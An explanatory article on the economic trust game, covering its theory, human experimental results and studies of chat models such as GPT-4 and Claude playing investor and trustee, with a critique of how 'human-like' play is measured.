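# Language models as investors and trustees in the trust game

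## How the trust game works and what theory predicts

The trust game is a two-player experiment that economists use to study trust between strangers. One player, the investor, starts with a sum of money and decides how much to send to the other player, the trustee. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, usually by three. The trustee then decides how much of the multiplied amount to send back, and may keep all of it. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced the game in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (1995), and many economists still call it the investment game. In the last few years researchers have also had chat models, the language models behind products such as ChatGPT, play the investor, the trustee or both.

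### The rules and the two measures

*How to identify trust and reciprocity* (Cox, 2004) describes and reuses the original version of the game. Each player starts with ten one-dollar bills. The investor may send any whole number of these dollars to an anonymous trustee in another room. The trustee keeps their own ten dollars whatever happens and decides only how much of the tripled transfer to return.

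Suppose the investor sends 5 of the 10 dollars. The trustee receives 15 and returns 6. The investor ends with 10 − 5 + 6 = 11 dollars and the trustee with 10 + 15 − 6 = 19, so both have gained.

Two numbers summarise such a round. The share sent is the amount sent divided by the investor's endowment (the money the investor held at the start), here 5/10 or 50%. Most studies treat it as a measure of trust. The share returned is the amount returned divided by the amount received, here 6/15 or 40%. Some papers divide by the amount sent instead, which makes the same 6 dollars 120%. The break-even return gives the investor back the amount sent. With a multiplier of three, it is one third of the amount received, or 5 dollars in the example. People typically send about half and return about a third, so investors roughly break even.

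Versions of the game differ in whether the trustee also has an endowment. In *Decomposing trust and trustworthiness* (Ashraf, Bohnet and Piankov, 2006), the investor started with 100 currency units and the trustee with none. Whether the trustee has an endowment changes what a fair-minded trustee should do, as the derivations below show.

Versions also differ in how the experimenter collects the trustee's decision. One way is to wait for the transfer and then ask how much the trustee will return. This gives no data on trustees whose investors send nothing, as 6 of Cox's 32 investors did, and only one return from each of the others, at an amount the investor chose. Under the strategy method, the trustee states in advance what they would return for every amount they might receive. Ashraf and colleagues had trustees do this for each possible transfer of 10, 20 and so on up to 100, and the ten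 answers from each person form a repayment curve. People might answer ten hypothetical questions differently from one real one. Ashraf and colleagues cite work by Brandts and Charness that found no such difference, though they acknowledge that there was little evidence either way.

### What self-interested players do

The investor starts with an endowment of E and the trustee with T, which is either E or zero. If the investor sends s and the trustee returns r, the investor ends with E − s + r and the trustee with T + 3s − r.

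The theoretical prediction assumes that both players care only about their own money and that each knows this about the other. Backward induction solves the game from its last move. The trustee moves last, and every unit returned lowers the trustee's payoff by one unit, so the trustee's best choice is r = 0 whatever s was. The investor can anticipate this and expects to end with E − s, so the investor's best choice is s = 0. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, the investor therefore sends nothing and the trustee returns nothing, so players who start with ten dollars each also end with ten dollars each.

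In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing plans alone. A subgame-perfect equilibrium also requires the trustee's plan to be the best response to every possible transfer, including transfers the investor never makes. If a trustee plans to return a fifth of anything received, the investor would lose money by sending any, so sends nothing, and the plan costs the trustee nothing. These plans form a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one, because the trustee would do better to keep everything if money did arrive. The strategy method can reveal this difference because the trustee states a repayment for every possible transfer, including amounts the investor may never send. The trustee's answers fit the subgame-perfect prediction only if every repayment is zero.

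Players who send and return money depart from the benchmark prediction for people who care only about their own payoffs. Cox points out that this does not refute game theory, because the theory does not specify what players should want. The sensible response to such data is to ask which other motives would produce them.

Repeating the game does not change the prediction if both players have fixed, selfish preferences and know the number of rounds. Suppose there are ten rounds, with a fresh endowment in each. No round follows the tenth, so it is the same as a one-round game. The trustee keeps everything and the investor sends nothing, however well they treated each other before. Nothing in round nine can then affect round ten, so the same reasoning applies to round nine and to each earlier round. Milchtaich and Weiss (2002), in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Dynamic Games*, give the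 same result for games like the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both end up worse off when both do so. They also describe an exception. If cooperating gradually changes the players' preferences so that betrayal becomes less attractive, cooperation no longer breaks down in the last rounds, and so it doesn't break down in the earlier ones either.

An uncertain end is another matter. Suppose that after each round another one follows with probability d. The investor sends all 10 dollars every round as long as the trustee has always returned some agreed amount r, and sends nothing ever again after a single default. A trustee who honours the arrangement gains 30 − r per round over an expected 1/(1 − d) rounds. A trustee who defaults gains 30 once and nothing afterwards. Honouring is at least as good when

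(30 − r)/(1 − d) ≥ 30, which simplifies to r/30 ≤ d.

A purely selfish trustee will return any share up to the probability that the game continues, and the investor needs at least a third back. If there is a 90% chance of another round, any returned share between one third and 90% can be part of an equilibrium, and so can nobody ever sending anything. Game theorists call the general version of this result the folk theorem. Repayment in an open-ended game is therefore poor evidence of kindness, because selfish trustees also have reason to repay. Berg and colleagues designed their experiment to exclude such reputation effects, along with binding promises and threats of punishment.

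### The joint total and the investor's problem

Each unit the investor sends is tripled, so it adds two units to the pair's joint total. If the investor starts with E, the trustee starts with T, and the investor sends s, the total is E + T + 2s. It is largest when the investor sends everything. If each player starts with ten dollars, sending everything raises the total from 20 to 40 dollars. The amount the trustee returns doesn't affect the total, because it only moves money from one player to the other.

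EconPort (2006), an online handbook of experimental economics, describes the case of full trust, in which the investor sends all ten dollars and is left with $0 while the trustee has $40. The investor ends up no worse off than at the start if the trustee returns at least $10, and the trustee does too if the amount returned is at most $30. Any return between $10 and $30 could therefore be acceptable to both players, but the selfish prediction excludes all of these outcomes.

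Rodriguez-Lara (2015), in *Equal distribution or equal payoffs?*, writes the investor's payoff as E + s(3y − 1), where E is the investor's endowment, s is the amount sent, and y is the share of the tripled transfer that the trustee returns. A self-interested investor who expects the same y at every amount and does not mind risk should send everything if y is above one third and nothing if it is below. Intermediate amounts need another explanation, such as caution or a belief that the trustee treats large transfers differently from small ones. An investor who cares about the joint total sends everything, whatever they expect back. A full transfer alone therefore doesn't show whether the investor is confident in the trustee or prefers a larger joint total.

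### Repayment curves for other motives

Each motive implies a different curve for the trustee's returns. A self-interested trustee returns nothing, whatever the investor sends. A trustee who cares only about the joint total is indifferent between all returns from 0 to 3s, because the return leaves the total unchanged, so this motive alone predicts almost nothing about trustees. A trustee who also cares even slightly about their own money will return nothing, while one who also cares slightly about equality will equalize the payoffs. Researchers therefore have to estimate the weights a player puts on the different payoffs, and they have done this for chatbots too.

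A trustee who wants both players to end with the same amount returns whatever solves

E − s + r = T + 3s − r.

If both players started with E, the solution is r = 2s, which is two thirds of the amount received at every s. If only the investor had an endowment, T is zero and the solution is r = 2s − E/2. This is negative for transfers below a quarter of the endowment, and because a return cannot be negative, the trustee returns nothing. For example, an investor who sends 10 out of 100 still has 90, while the trustee has 30, so a trustee who likes equality has no reason to give the investor money. With larger transfers, the trustee becomes the richer player, and the share returned rises from zero to one half when the investor sends everything. The trustee then holds 300 and returns 150.

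Ambec, Garapin and colleagues (2016) point out that in that last case, if the trustee sends back half, the payoffs are equal and the joint total is as large as it can be. This is impossible if the trustee cannot send anything back. An investor who wants equal payoffs can then send only a quarter of the endowment (25 out of 100), so that each player ends with 75 and the pair forgoes half of the possible 300.

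Few people would pay any price for exact equality. Rodriguez-Lara models a trustee who weighs their own payoff against the gap between the two players. The trustee maximises their own payoff minus α/2 times the square of that gap, where α measures how much the gap bothers them. Setting the derivative to zero gives

r = 2s + (T − E)/2 − 1/(4α).

This is the equal-payoff return minus a constant, and the constant shrinks as α grows. Suppose the constant is 20 and both players start with 100. The trustee returns nothing on a transfer of 10, 80 out of 150 on a transfer of 50, and 180 out of 300 on a transfer of 100. The share returned therefore rises from 0 to 53% to 60%. This trustee considers only final payoffs, but a reader who saw only the shares might conclude that the trustee was rewarding larger acts of trust.

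Studies disagree about whether real trustees consider final payoffs. Rodriguez-Lara used an experiment in Valencia that varied the endowments between 10 and 40. Trustees returned an average of 22% of what they received, whether the investor or the trustee started out richer. An equality motive predicts that they would return a much larger share when the trustee started out richer. Only 22 trustees in the first condition and 31 in the second received anything, but the results show no hint of the predicted difference. Stringhi (2026), in *Guilt and Fairness*, found that initial allocations did matter in a simpler game in which the trustee either shares or does not. Doubling the investor's initial allocation cut the frequency of sharing from 44.1% to 20.3%. I would not expect one rule about endowments to explain both results.

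### Reciprocity, and why one return settles nothing

Cox defines positive reciprocity as a motivation to repay generous or helpful actions with generous or helpful actions. Altruism and a taste for equality depend only on how much each person has, whereas positive reciprocity is also conditional on how they came to have it. A reciprocal trustee returns more after a kind act than they would from the same distribution of money without one. Reciprocity can also be negative, as when a trustee sees a transfer of 10 out of 100 as an insult and may punish it by keeping everything.

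There is no agreed prediction of how much a reciprocal trustee returns at each amount received, because it depends on what counts as kind and how much kindness should be rewarded. Rodriguez-Lara's minimum standard is that a reciprocal trustee returns at least what was sent, which is a third of the amount received, whatever the endowments. Ashraf and colleagues instead test whether the share returned rises with the amount received, after allowing for how generous the trustee is anyway. A trustee who returns exactly a third at every amount is reciprocal by the first standard but not the second, so findings of "reciprocity" in different papers may not be comparable.

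The table gives the predicted return for an investor's endowment of 100, with the share of the amount received in brackets.

| Trustee's motive | 10 sent, 30 received | 50 sent, 150 received | 100 sent, 300 received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| Equal final payoffs, both players start with 100 | 20 (67%) | 100 (67%) | 200 (67%) |
| Equal final payoffs, only the investor starts with 100 | 0 (0%) | 50 (33%) | 150 (50%) |
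| Largest joint total | anything from 0 to 30 | anything from 0 to 150 | anything from 0 to 300 |
| Reciprocity as exact repayment of the amount sent | 10 (33%) | 50 (33%) | 100 (33%) |
| Reciprocity in general | more than without the investor's choice; little or nothing if the transfer seems mean | more than without the investor's choice | more than without the investor's choice |

In the middle column, in the version where only the investor has an endowment, a trustee receives 150 and returns 50. An egalitarian would do this, and so would someone who merely pays back what was sent. A trustee concerned only with the joint total might do it as well. Returning 50 therefore rules out strict self-interest but few other motives.

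Observing returns at several transfer sizes helps distinguish between motives. At a transfer of 10, the egalitarian returns nothing and the repayer returns 10. At 100, the egalitarian returns 150 and the repayer returns 100. But even knowing the return at every transfer size may not be enough to establish reciprocity. Trustees in an experiment by Ashraf and colleagues returned a larger share of larger amounts, as reciprocity would suggest. The researchers then used a separate giving task to estimate how each trustee liked to divide money, and calculated the returns that this preference alone would produce. Once they controlled for these calculated returns, the remaining effect of the amount received was close to zero.

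For a cleaner test, Cox gave one group of trustees the same sums that trustees in the real game had received, but without an investor choosing to send them. They passed on 2.06 dollars on average, compared with 4.94 dollars in the real game, and Cox attributes the difference to reciprocity. The statistical support was uneven, as one of his three direct comparisons found no significant difference. Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, repeated the design online with participants in the United States. Investors again sent less when the trustee could return nothing, but trustees did not return significantly less when the money had arrived automatically. Since reciprocity is this hard to find in people even with a control designed to isolate it, a single return from a chat model cannot establish it.

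### Putting the game to a chat model

A chat model continues a piece of text, called the prompt, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For the trust game, the prompt gives the rules, the player's role, the amounts and the question. Normally no money changes hands, so "self-interest" in a model means only that its answers match those of a player who maximises the payoff the prompt assigns to that player.

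At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one according to a setting called temperature. At temperature 1 the software uses the model's probabilities as they are, lower settings favour the most likely tokens, and at 0 it always takes the most likely one. Suppose a model playing the investor with 10 dollars answers "5" with probability 0.6 and "10" with probability 0.4. At temperature 1 its average transfer is 7. At temperature 0.5 the probability of "5" rises to about 0.69, and at 0 the model sends 5 every time. The model's "average trust" therefore depends on the temperature, even when the prompt stays the same.

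Because a model's answers vary, researchers use repeated sampling, giving it the same prompt many times, each time in a new conversation with no memory of the others. A hundred answers collected this way are not comparable to answers from a hundred people, because the model's answers vary through random sampling, while human answers vary mostly because people differ. A large number of samples gives a very precise estimate of the average for that prompt, but doesn't show how the model would answer a reworded one. Repeated sampling also makes the strategy method easy to use. A researcher can ask about each possible transfer in a separate conversation so that no answer influences the next, which is hardly possible with a human trustee. Asking about all the amounts in a single prompt is a different procedure and may give a smoother curve, because the model's earlier answers are then part of the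 text it continues.

Some studies prompt the model to play a persona, a described character such as a 45-year-old nurse with a certain income. Varying the persona brings back some differences between "subjects", but these depend on what the model associates with the description. In self-play, one model makes both players' decisions.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Unlike a model that answers immediately, it can work through all of the backward induction above before giving an amount. Providers replace their models every few months, sometimes under the same product name, so a result applies to a particular version at a particular date.

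## What people do in the trust game

People generally depart from the equilibrium, in which the investor sends nothing. In the experiment that introduced the game, 30 of 32 investors sent something, and most later experiments have had similar results. Behaviour otherwise varies a good deal with who plays, how the experimenter pays them and whom they think they are playing with.

### The original experiment

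Berg and colleagues recruited undergraduates at the University of Minnesota and used a procedure that hid each player's choices from the other players and the experimenters. The 32 investors sent an average of 5.16 of their 10 dollars, but few sent close to that amount. Six sent 5 dollars, five sent all 10, two sent nothing, and the others chose every remaining amount except 9.

Of the 28 trustees whose investors had sent more than one dollar, 12 returned nothing or a single dollar, 12 returned more than the investor had sent, and only four returned an amount in between. Cox reports an average return of 4.66 dollars, which left investors with an average loss of 50 cents.

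The losses were uneven. Investors who sent 5 dollars got back 7.17 on average, and those who sent 10 got back 10.20. These averages imply that the other 19 investors who sent something put in a total of 85 dollars and got back only about 55. Perhaps trustees felt they should reciprocate when an investor sent half or all of the endowment, although the two averages come from only eleven investors.

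A further 28 pairs played after reading a summary of what the first 32 had done. This "social history" could have raised or lowered transfers, because it showed investors that many trustees had kept the money but that transfers of 5 and 10 dollars had paid off. The average transfer barely changed, at 5.36 dollars. Half of the investors sent either 5 or 10, up from about a third, but the increase was not statistically significant. The average return rose to 6.46 dollars, mostly because trustees gave back more after full transfers, now 13.17 dollars on average. Investors therefore gained an average of 1.10 dollars, though the difference in returns was significant only at the 10% level. Berg and colleagues concluded that reciprocity is a basic element of human behaviour.

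### What changes in the procedure do

In *Trust games*, Johnson and Mislin (2011) collected 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and examined which features of an experiment affect how much people send and return. They found that investors send less when payment is random, when their partner is simulated, and when the experiment is in Africa rather than North America. Trustees return less if they are students, if they play both roles, or if the multiplier is lower. Hiding choices from the experimenter, as Berg and colleagues took great care to do, makes no significant difference.

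Some of these conditions are built into most trust games with chat models. The model's partner is usually simulated, and in self-play the same model takes both roles. People send or return less under those conditions than in the standard game, so a model that sends or returns less than the usual human average might still match people who played under similar conditions.

The multiplier also complicates comparisons. Trustees return less when the amount sent is doubled than when it is tripled, even though investors need a larger share back to break even (half rather than a third).

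Johnson and Mislin's *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier version of the meta-analysis, covered 84 replications in 29 countries. Investors sent an average of 31% of their endowment in one study and 76% in another. Differences in procedure accounted for about 40% of the variance between studies in the share sent and about 30% in the share returned. The familiar figures of half sent and a third returned, which Ashraf and colleagues take from Colin Camerer's 2003 survey, are therefore in the middle of a wide range.

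The share returned also depends on how it is averaged. Johnson and Mislin divide the average amount returned by the average amount available, which gives large transfers more weight. Suppose one trustee receives 3 dollars and returns nothing, and another receives 30 and returns 15. Their method gives 15/33, or 45%, while the average of the two individual shares is 25%. A comparison between people and models has to use the same method for both.

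### How much of the transfer is trust

An investor may send money without expecting any of it back. To measure this, Cox ran a dictator control, in which the transfer was still tripled but the recipient could not return any money. People sent 3.63 dollars on average, compared with 5.97 in the trust game. In the control, 19 of the 30 people sent something and four sent all 10 dollars, whereas 13 of the 32 investors in the trust game sent all 10. If the difference of 2.34 dollars between the averages is due to trust, about 60% of the average transfer in the trust game was generosity.

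That percentage varies between experiments. *Implications of Game Triads for Observations of Trust and Reciprocity* (Cox, 2000) describes an earlier experiment in which investors sent $6.00 in the game and $5.81 in the control, so there was no evidence of trust. The stakes and rules were the same, but the participants knew that a second task would follow, and Cox excluded three people in the control who seemed to have misunderstood the task. The online replication by Drucker and colleagues again found a difference between the game and the control.

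Cox compared different groups of people, whereas Ashraf and colleagues had the same people play both versions. They studied 359 students in Russia, South Africa and the United States, and also asked investors how much they expected back. Investors sent an average of 45 of their 100 units. In the control, where everyone made a transfer, the average was 24. Based on these averages, roughly half of the transfer seems to be trust. However, 24 of the 179 investors sent less in the trust game than they gave away in the control, so subtracting the control transfer would give them a negative amount of trust.

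The researchers therefore estimated how expectations and generosity each related to the amount sent. In a regression that included both, an investor who expected a share one percentage point higher sent about one unit more, and an investor who gave one unit more in the control sent about 0.4 units more. Expectations explained more of the variation between investors than generosity did. Background characteristics and attitudes to risk explained 15% of the variance in transfers. Adding expectations raised this to 58%, and then adding generosity raised it only to 62%.

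However, only 36% of the investors who sent something expected to get back more than they sent, while 26% expected to break even and 38% expected a loss. Generosity partly explains why people sent money without expecting a profit, and Ashraf and colleagues suggest that people also enjoy the act of trusting. People sent less in the trust game when they played the control games first (37 units) than when they began with the trust game (52 units).

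### How repayment changes with the amount sent

A repayment curve can show either the amount returned or the share returned. When it shows the amount, returning exactly what was sent gives a slope of 1, and equalizing payoffs gives a slope of 2 if both players start with the same endowment. A straight line through zero on this curve means the share returned is constant.

Cox estimated the slope of the amount returned, meaning how much more trustees returned for each additional dollar sent. It was 0.69 in Berg and colleagues' original treatment, 1.11 in their social-history treatment and 1.17 in Cox's own earlier experiment. The first estimate is imprecise, and none of the three differs significantly from 1. All three are too low to equalize payoffs. The estimated lines also start close to zero, so these trustees returned more money after larger transfers but, as far as such small samples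 can show, roughly the same share.

Ashraf and colleagues have much better data for this purpose, because each of their trustees stated a return for ten different transfers. In their regression, the share returned rose by about 0.05 percentage points for each extra unit received, or about 14 points over the full range of 30 to 300 units. The average share was 27%, so the fitted line runs from about 20% after the smallest transfer to about 34% after the largest. An investor can expect 6 back after sending 10, about 39 after sending 50, and about 100 after sending 100. On average, investors lost money at every transfer except the largest, where they broke even. Their guesses were right for most transfers but too optimistic for the largest, from which they expected 150 back.

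Whether the share trustees return rises with the amount sent or stays flat may depend on the version of the game. Ashraf and colleagues gave trustees no endowment, in which case a taste for equality implies a rising share. In the experiments that Cox analysed, both players started with 10 dollars, and the same taste implies a constant share. But trustees in the Valencia experiment that Rodriguez-Lara used seemed to ignore the starting endowments, which is a reason to doubt this explanation. And in Berg and colleagues' original treatment, the share returned was lower after transfers of 10 dollars (34%) than after transfers of 5 dollars (48%). A study that reports a rising share for a chat model therefore can't show whether the model matches human behaviour unless it compares the model with people who played the same version.

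Average curves also hide large differences between trustees. In Cox's 2004 data, 13 trustees received the full 30 dollars. Four returned nothing, three returned 20, which left both players with 20, and the others fell in between. Only five of the 13 returned at least the 10 dollars the investor had sent. Some of this variation is predictable. Ashraf and colleagues estimate that a person who splits money equally in a simple giving task returns a share about 15 percentage points higher than a person who gives nothing. But their fullest regressions, which include the amount received, generosity and personal background, explain less than a quarter of the variance in the shares returned.

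### The people whom researchers compare with models

Comparisons between chat models and people rely heavily on two human datasets, neither of which comes from the classic experiments.

One source of data on human play is MobLab, a platform that teachers use to run economic games in class. Its players come from many countries, but most are students. Student trustees return less than others in Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis, so a model that returns more than MobLab's players may be no more generous than the general public. Partners are also likely to be classmates, so they are not quite the anonymous strangers of the original design. Some players may have learned the equilibrium prediction in the same course, but this probably matters little, because Ashraf and colleagues found that economics students did not send or return significantly different amounts from other students.

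The other, much smaller dataset comes from *Testosterone Administration Moderates Effect of Social Environment on Trust in Women* (Buskens, Raub and colleagues, 2016), a study of 82 healthy young women in Utrecht with an average age of 22. Each took either testosterone or a placebo four hours before playing. The investor and the trustee both started with 12 units. The investor could send only 0, 4, 8 or 12, and the trustee could return any amount up to everything they then held, including their own 12 units. Each woman kept the same role throughout and played six one-round games, each with a different partner, and one six-round game with a single partner.

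Investors sent 6.37 units on average in the one-round games and 7.85 in the repeated game. After a transfer of 12 units, which became 36, trustees returned 11.5 in the one-round games and 20.5 in the repeated game. The repeated game had a known last round, so repetition should make no difference if everyone is certain that everyone else is selfish. Buskens and colleagues explain the difference by allowing for uncertainty about this. If the investor thinks the trustee might be unselfish, even a selfish trustee has reason to share in the early rounds, because refusing would reveal their selfishness and end the investments.

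This experiment is better suited to studying hormones than to serving as a general human benchmark. All the participants were women, and the 480 investment decisions came from only 40 investors, who learned after every game what their partner had done. The testosterone probably distorts the overall averages little, because investors who took it did not send less in one-round games than those who took a placebo. But women who took testosterone and whose finger lengths suggested high exposure to it before birth sent practically the same amount in one-round and repeated games. The other three groups, divided by treatment and finger length, sent between 1.4 and 2.4 units more in repeated games. Each of the four groups contained about ten investors.

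The table compares the human results. The share returned is the average amount returned divided by the average amount received, with two exceptions. The figure from Ashraf and colleagues is an average over all ten possible transfers, and the figure from Buskens and colleagues is for full transfers only.

| Experiment | Share sent | Share sent when nothing can come back | Share returned |
|---|---|---|---|
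| Berg and colleagues, no history | 52% | not measured | 30% |
| Berg and colleagues, social history | 54% | not measured | 40% |
| Cox, earlier experiment | 60% | 58% | 40% |
| Cox, 2004 | 60% | 36% | 28% |
| Ashraf and colleagues | 45% | 24% | 27% |
| Buskens and colleagues, one round | 53% | not measured | 32% |
| Buskens and colleagues, six rounds | 65% | not measured | 57% |

### What "human-like" can mean

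A model that returns 40% of what it receives is close to the Minnesota trustees who had read the social history and well above those who had not, so whether it is "human-like" depends on which row of the table it is compared with. Differences within a country can matter more than nationality. Ashraf and colleagues found no significant differences between Americans, Russians and South Africans, but within South Africa white investors sent 52 units on average and nonwhite investors sent 33.

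Averages are also a weak test, because very different behaviour can produce the same average. An investor who always sends 5 dollars has the same average as a group in which half send nothing and half send 10. Berg and colleagues in Minnesota and Cox in Arizona both had American students play the same game, and their investors sent similar amounts on average, 5.16 and 5.97 dollars. But five of the 32 investors in Minnesota sent everything, compared with 13 of the 32 in Arizona.

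The entropy of a distribution of choices measures, in bits, how unpredictable a choice is. It is 0 if everyone does the same thing and 1 for a fair coin toss. Jiang, Lunawat and Shapiro (2015), in *The impact of financial histories on individuals and societies*, calculated it for Berg and colleagues' data. The investors' choices had an entropy of 3.14 bits, not far below the 3.46 bits for picking at random from the eleven possible amounts. Among investors who had read the social history, it fell to 2.88 bits. Jiang and colleagues then ran five new sessions, four of them with a report on the session before, and found a weaker and less consistent decline. A chat model that sends 5 dollars every time would be very close to the Minnesota average but have an entropy of zero, far below that of any group of people in these experiments.

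Requiring only that a model's choice lie within the human range makes a test even easier to pass. The Minnesota investors chose every whole number of dollars from 0 to 10 except 9, so nearly any answer would pass.

The human averages are uncertain. Cox reports a standard deviation of 2.94 dollars for the 32 investors in the original treatment, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4.1 to 6.2 dollars for the average transfer. The interval for the average return is about 2.7 to 6.7 dollars. Sampling a model thousands of times narrows the interval around the model's average but not the intervals around the human averages.

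## Chat models asked for a single decision without a persona

The simplest way to test a chat model is to give it the instructions that human players received, ask for one decision, and repeat the question in many separate conversations. Researchers at the University of Michigan, Stanford and MobLab have done this with several generations of models, always using MobLab's mostly student players for comparison. Their latest paper, *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (Jackson, Manning and colleagues, 2026), discloses that one author is MobLab's chief executive and that two others advise the company and own stakes in it. These studies share researchers and human data, so they don't independently confirm one another.

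### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as investors

In *A Turing Test*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each model played each role 30 times at temperature 1, with only the default instruction to be a helpful assistant. The investor started with 100 dollars and the trustee with nothing, and the trustee received three times the amount the investor sent.

GPT-4 usually sent exactly half and apparently never sent more. GPT-3.5 most often sent 30 dollars, and its answers ranged from 20 to 60 with an average of 36. People made more extreme choices, and a sizeable group sent everything.

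The other averages follow from the payoffs that Mei and colleagues report. If the investor sends s dollars, the two players' payoffs add up to 100 + 2s dollars. This total averaged 192.14 dollars when GPT-4 was the investor and 187.36 when a person was, so GPT-4 sent about 46 dollars on average and people about 44. Mei and colleagues write in a figure caption that both models invested more than people on average, but according to their own payoffs this is wrong for GPT-3.5, which sent about 7 dollars less.

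Results vary considerably between versions of a model. Mei and colleagues also tested the website versions of ChatGPT in February 2023. The free version sent 37 dollars on average, much like GPT-3.5. The paid version sent only 20 dollars on average and most often 10, and its answers often contained words such as "risk", "losing" and "guarantee". The paid version differed far more from GPT-4, released a few weeks later, than GPT-4 did from people.

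### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as trustees

Mei and colleagues asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 how much they would return after investments of 10, 50 and 100 dollars. Both models always returned some money, although a significant portion of the human trustees returned none. After an investment of 50 dollars, which tripled to 150, people returned 59 on average, GPT-4 returned 89 and GPT-3.5 returned 112.50.

GPT-4 usually returned either two thirds of the amount it received, which equals the original investment plus half of the profit, or half of the amount it received. Returning two thirds was more common after the smaller investments, and returning half was more common after an investment of $100. GPT-3.5 usually returned two thirds at every investment size but sometimes returned much more, including everything it had received. It returned an average of 75% after investments of $10 and $50 and 80% after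 an investment of $100.

The table compares GPT-4's most common return with the return that would leave both players with the same amount.

| Amount sent | Amount received | GPT-4's most common return | Return that equalizes payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 20 (67%) | none, as even a return of 0 leaves the investor richer |
| 50 | 150 | 100 (67%) | 50 (33%) |
| 100 | 300 | 150 (50%) | 150 (50%) |

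GPT-4 therefore returned a smaller share as the investment grew, whereas people tended to return a larger one. A trustee who wants equal payoffs would also return a larger share as the investment grew in this version of the game. GPT-4's usual answer would equalize payoffs only when the investor sends everything. Three points give a very rough repayment curve, and they don't show where between 50 and 100 dollars GPT-4 switches rules.

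An investor paired with a trustee that behaved like GPT-4 would earn the most by sending all 100 dollars, which would usually bring back 150. Sending 50 would leave the investor with about 139 in total. As an investor, GPT-4 sent only about half, so either it did not expect the trustee to return as much as it did in that role, or it was not maximizing its earnings.

### Asking for an explanation or for both roles

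Mei and colleagues report that the models became significantly more generous when asked to explain their choices. The evidence comes mainly from the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split money with another. GPT-3.5 increased its average gift in that game from 35 to 46 dollars. The effects were smaller in the trust game. GPT-4 sent slightly more as an investor and, as a trustee, returned the investment plus half the profit even more often. GPT-3.5's investments varied more, but the shift was not statistically significant.

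Playing both roles in one conversation had clearer effects. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both invested more after they had answered as the trustee, especially if the trustee question involved a large investment, and both returned more after they had answered as the investor. The distribution of GPT-4's returns then had a single peak at the investment plus half the profit, and GPT-3.5 gave the investor more than two thirds of the profit.

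Mei and colleagues compare these shifts to learning from experience. I think this is generous, because the models seem to have received no feedback between the two questions. The only change was that the conversation now contained the first question and the model's answer. That answer might encourage investment by making a generous trustee seem more likely, but it might also just make large numbers or words like "fair" more likely in the next reply.

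### The behavioural Turing test

In Alan Turing's original test, an interrogator talks to a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Mei and colleagues replace the interrogator with a calculation. They pick one of the model's answers and one human choice at random, and count the player whose amount is more common among human players as more likely to be human. If the amounts are equally common, the round is a tie. They repeat this 10,000 times, then do the same with two randomly chosen people as a baseline. A model passes if it does at least as well as a random person.

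Suppose 40% of people send $100, 30% send nothing, 20% send $50 and 10% send $30. A model that always sends $50 loses whenever the person sent $100 or nothing, which is 70% of the time. It ties 20% of the time and wins 10%. A model that always sends $100 wins 60% of the time and never loses, even though the average amount people send is $53. A model therefore does best on the test by giving the most common human answer, and it can pass without matching the human average or spread.

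Mei and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. If the interrogator also knew how the model behaves, a model that always gave the most common human answer would lose every time, because people never all give the same answer. They prefer their own version because Turing's interrogator had no such knowledge.

On average across the study's eight game roles, GPT-4 passed, winning 45% of rounds and losing 31%, while GPT-3.5 failed, winning 30% and losing 45%. As a trustee, GPT-4 won 53% and lost 28%. As an investor, it won 25% and lost 65%, whereas two random people each win about 42% of the time in that role. The abstract's description of GPT-4's behaviour as "statistically indistinguishable from a random human" is not true of GPT-4 as an investor.

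Comparing averages gives the opposite result in both roles. As an investor, GPT-4 failed the test because relatively few people send half, even though its average investment was within about 3 dollars of the human average. It passed as a trustee because the amounts it returned were common ones, but its average return was 30 dollars above the human average. So whether GPT-4 plays the trust game "like a human" depends on whether one compares averages or typical answers. The 10,000 repetitions don't make either result more certain, since they all draw on about 30 answers per model.

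### Five model families in 2024

Xie, Liu and colleagues (*How Different AI Chatbots Behave?*, 2024) gave the same games to models from OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Mistral available at the end of July 2024. They collected 50 valid answers from each model in each role. All five leading models invested close to half of their money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sent 53.20 dollars on average and Gemini 1.5 Pro 51.20, while the other three mostly sent exactly 50.

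The trustees differed more. Xie and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to return 100 of 150 dollars. They don't state average returns, but readers can calculate them to within about a dollar from the measurements of how far each model falls short of purely selfish and purely selfless play. The same calculation gives the right averages for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people in the earlier study. In the table, a win means the player's choice was more common among people than a randomly drawn person's choice.

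| Player | Average sent (of 100) | Average returned (of 150) | Wins and losses as investor | Wins and losses as trustee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobLab players | 44 | 59 | 42%, 43% | 41%, 41% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 36 | 113 | 22%, 68% | 53%, 30% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 46 | 89 | 25%, 65% | 53%, 28% |
| GPT-4o | about 50 | 94 | 31%, 57% | 65%, 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 99 | 23%, 69% | 75%, 1% |
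| Llama 3.1 405B | about 50 | 75 | 31%, 57% | 23%, 66% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51 | 79 | 13%, 80% | 33%, 55% |
| Mistral Large 2 | about 50 | 78 | 31%, 58% | 30%, 58% |

Every model returned more than people did on average and did worse than a random person as an investor. As a trustee, Claude nearly always returned 100 dollars, and it lost only 1% of rounds and tied 24%. This implies that about a quarter of the human trustees also returned 100 and that hardly any other amount was more common. Claude gave the typical human answer almost every time, but its average was 40 dollars above the human average because many people returned much less. Llama's average was closer to the human one, but it did far worse on the test.

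The investor starts with 100 dollars, sends 50 and keeps 50. The trustee receives 150. If the trustee returns 100, the investor ends with 150 dollars and the trustee with 50.

A self-interested trustee would keep all 150. A trustee who wanted equal payoffs would return 50, leaving both players with 100. Neither motive explains returning 100, which leaves the investor with three times as much as the trustee.

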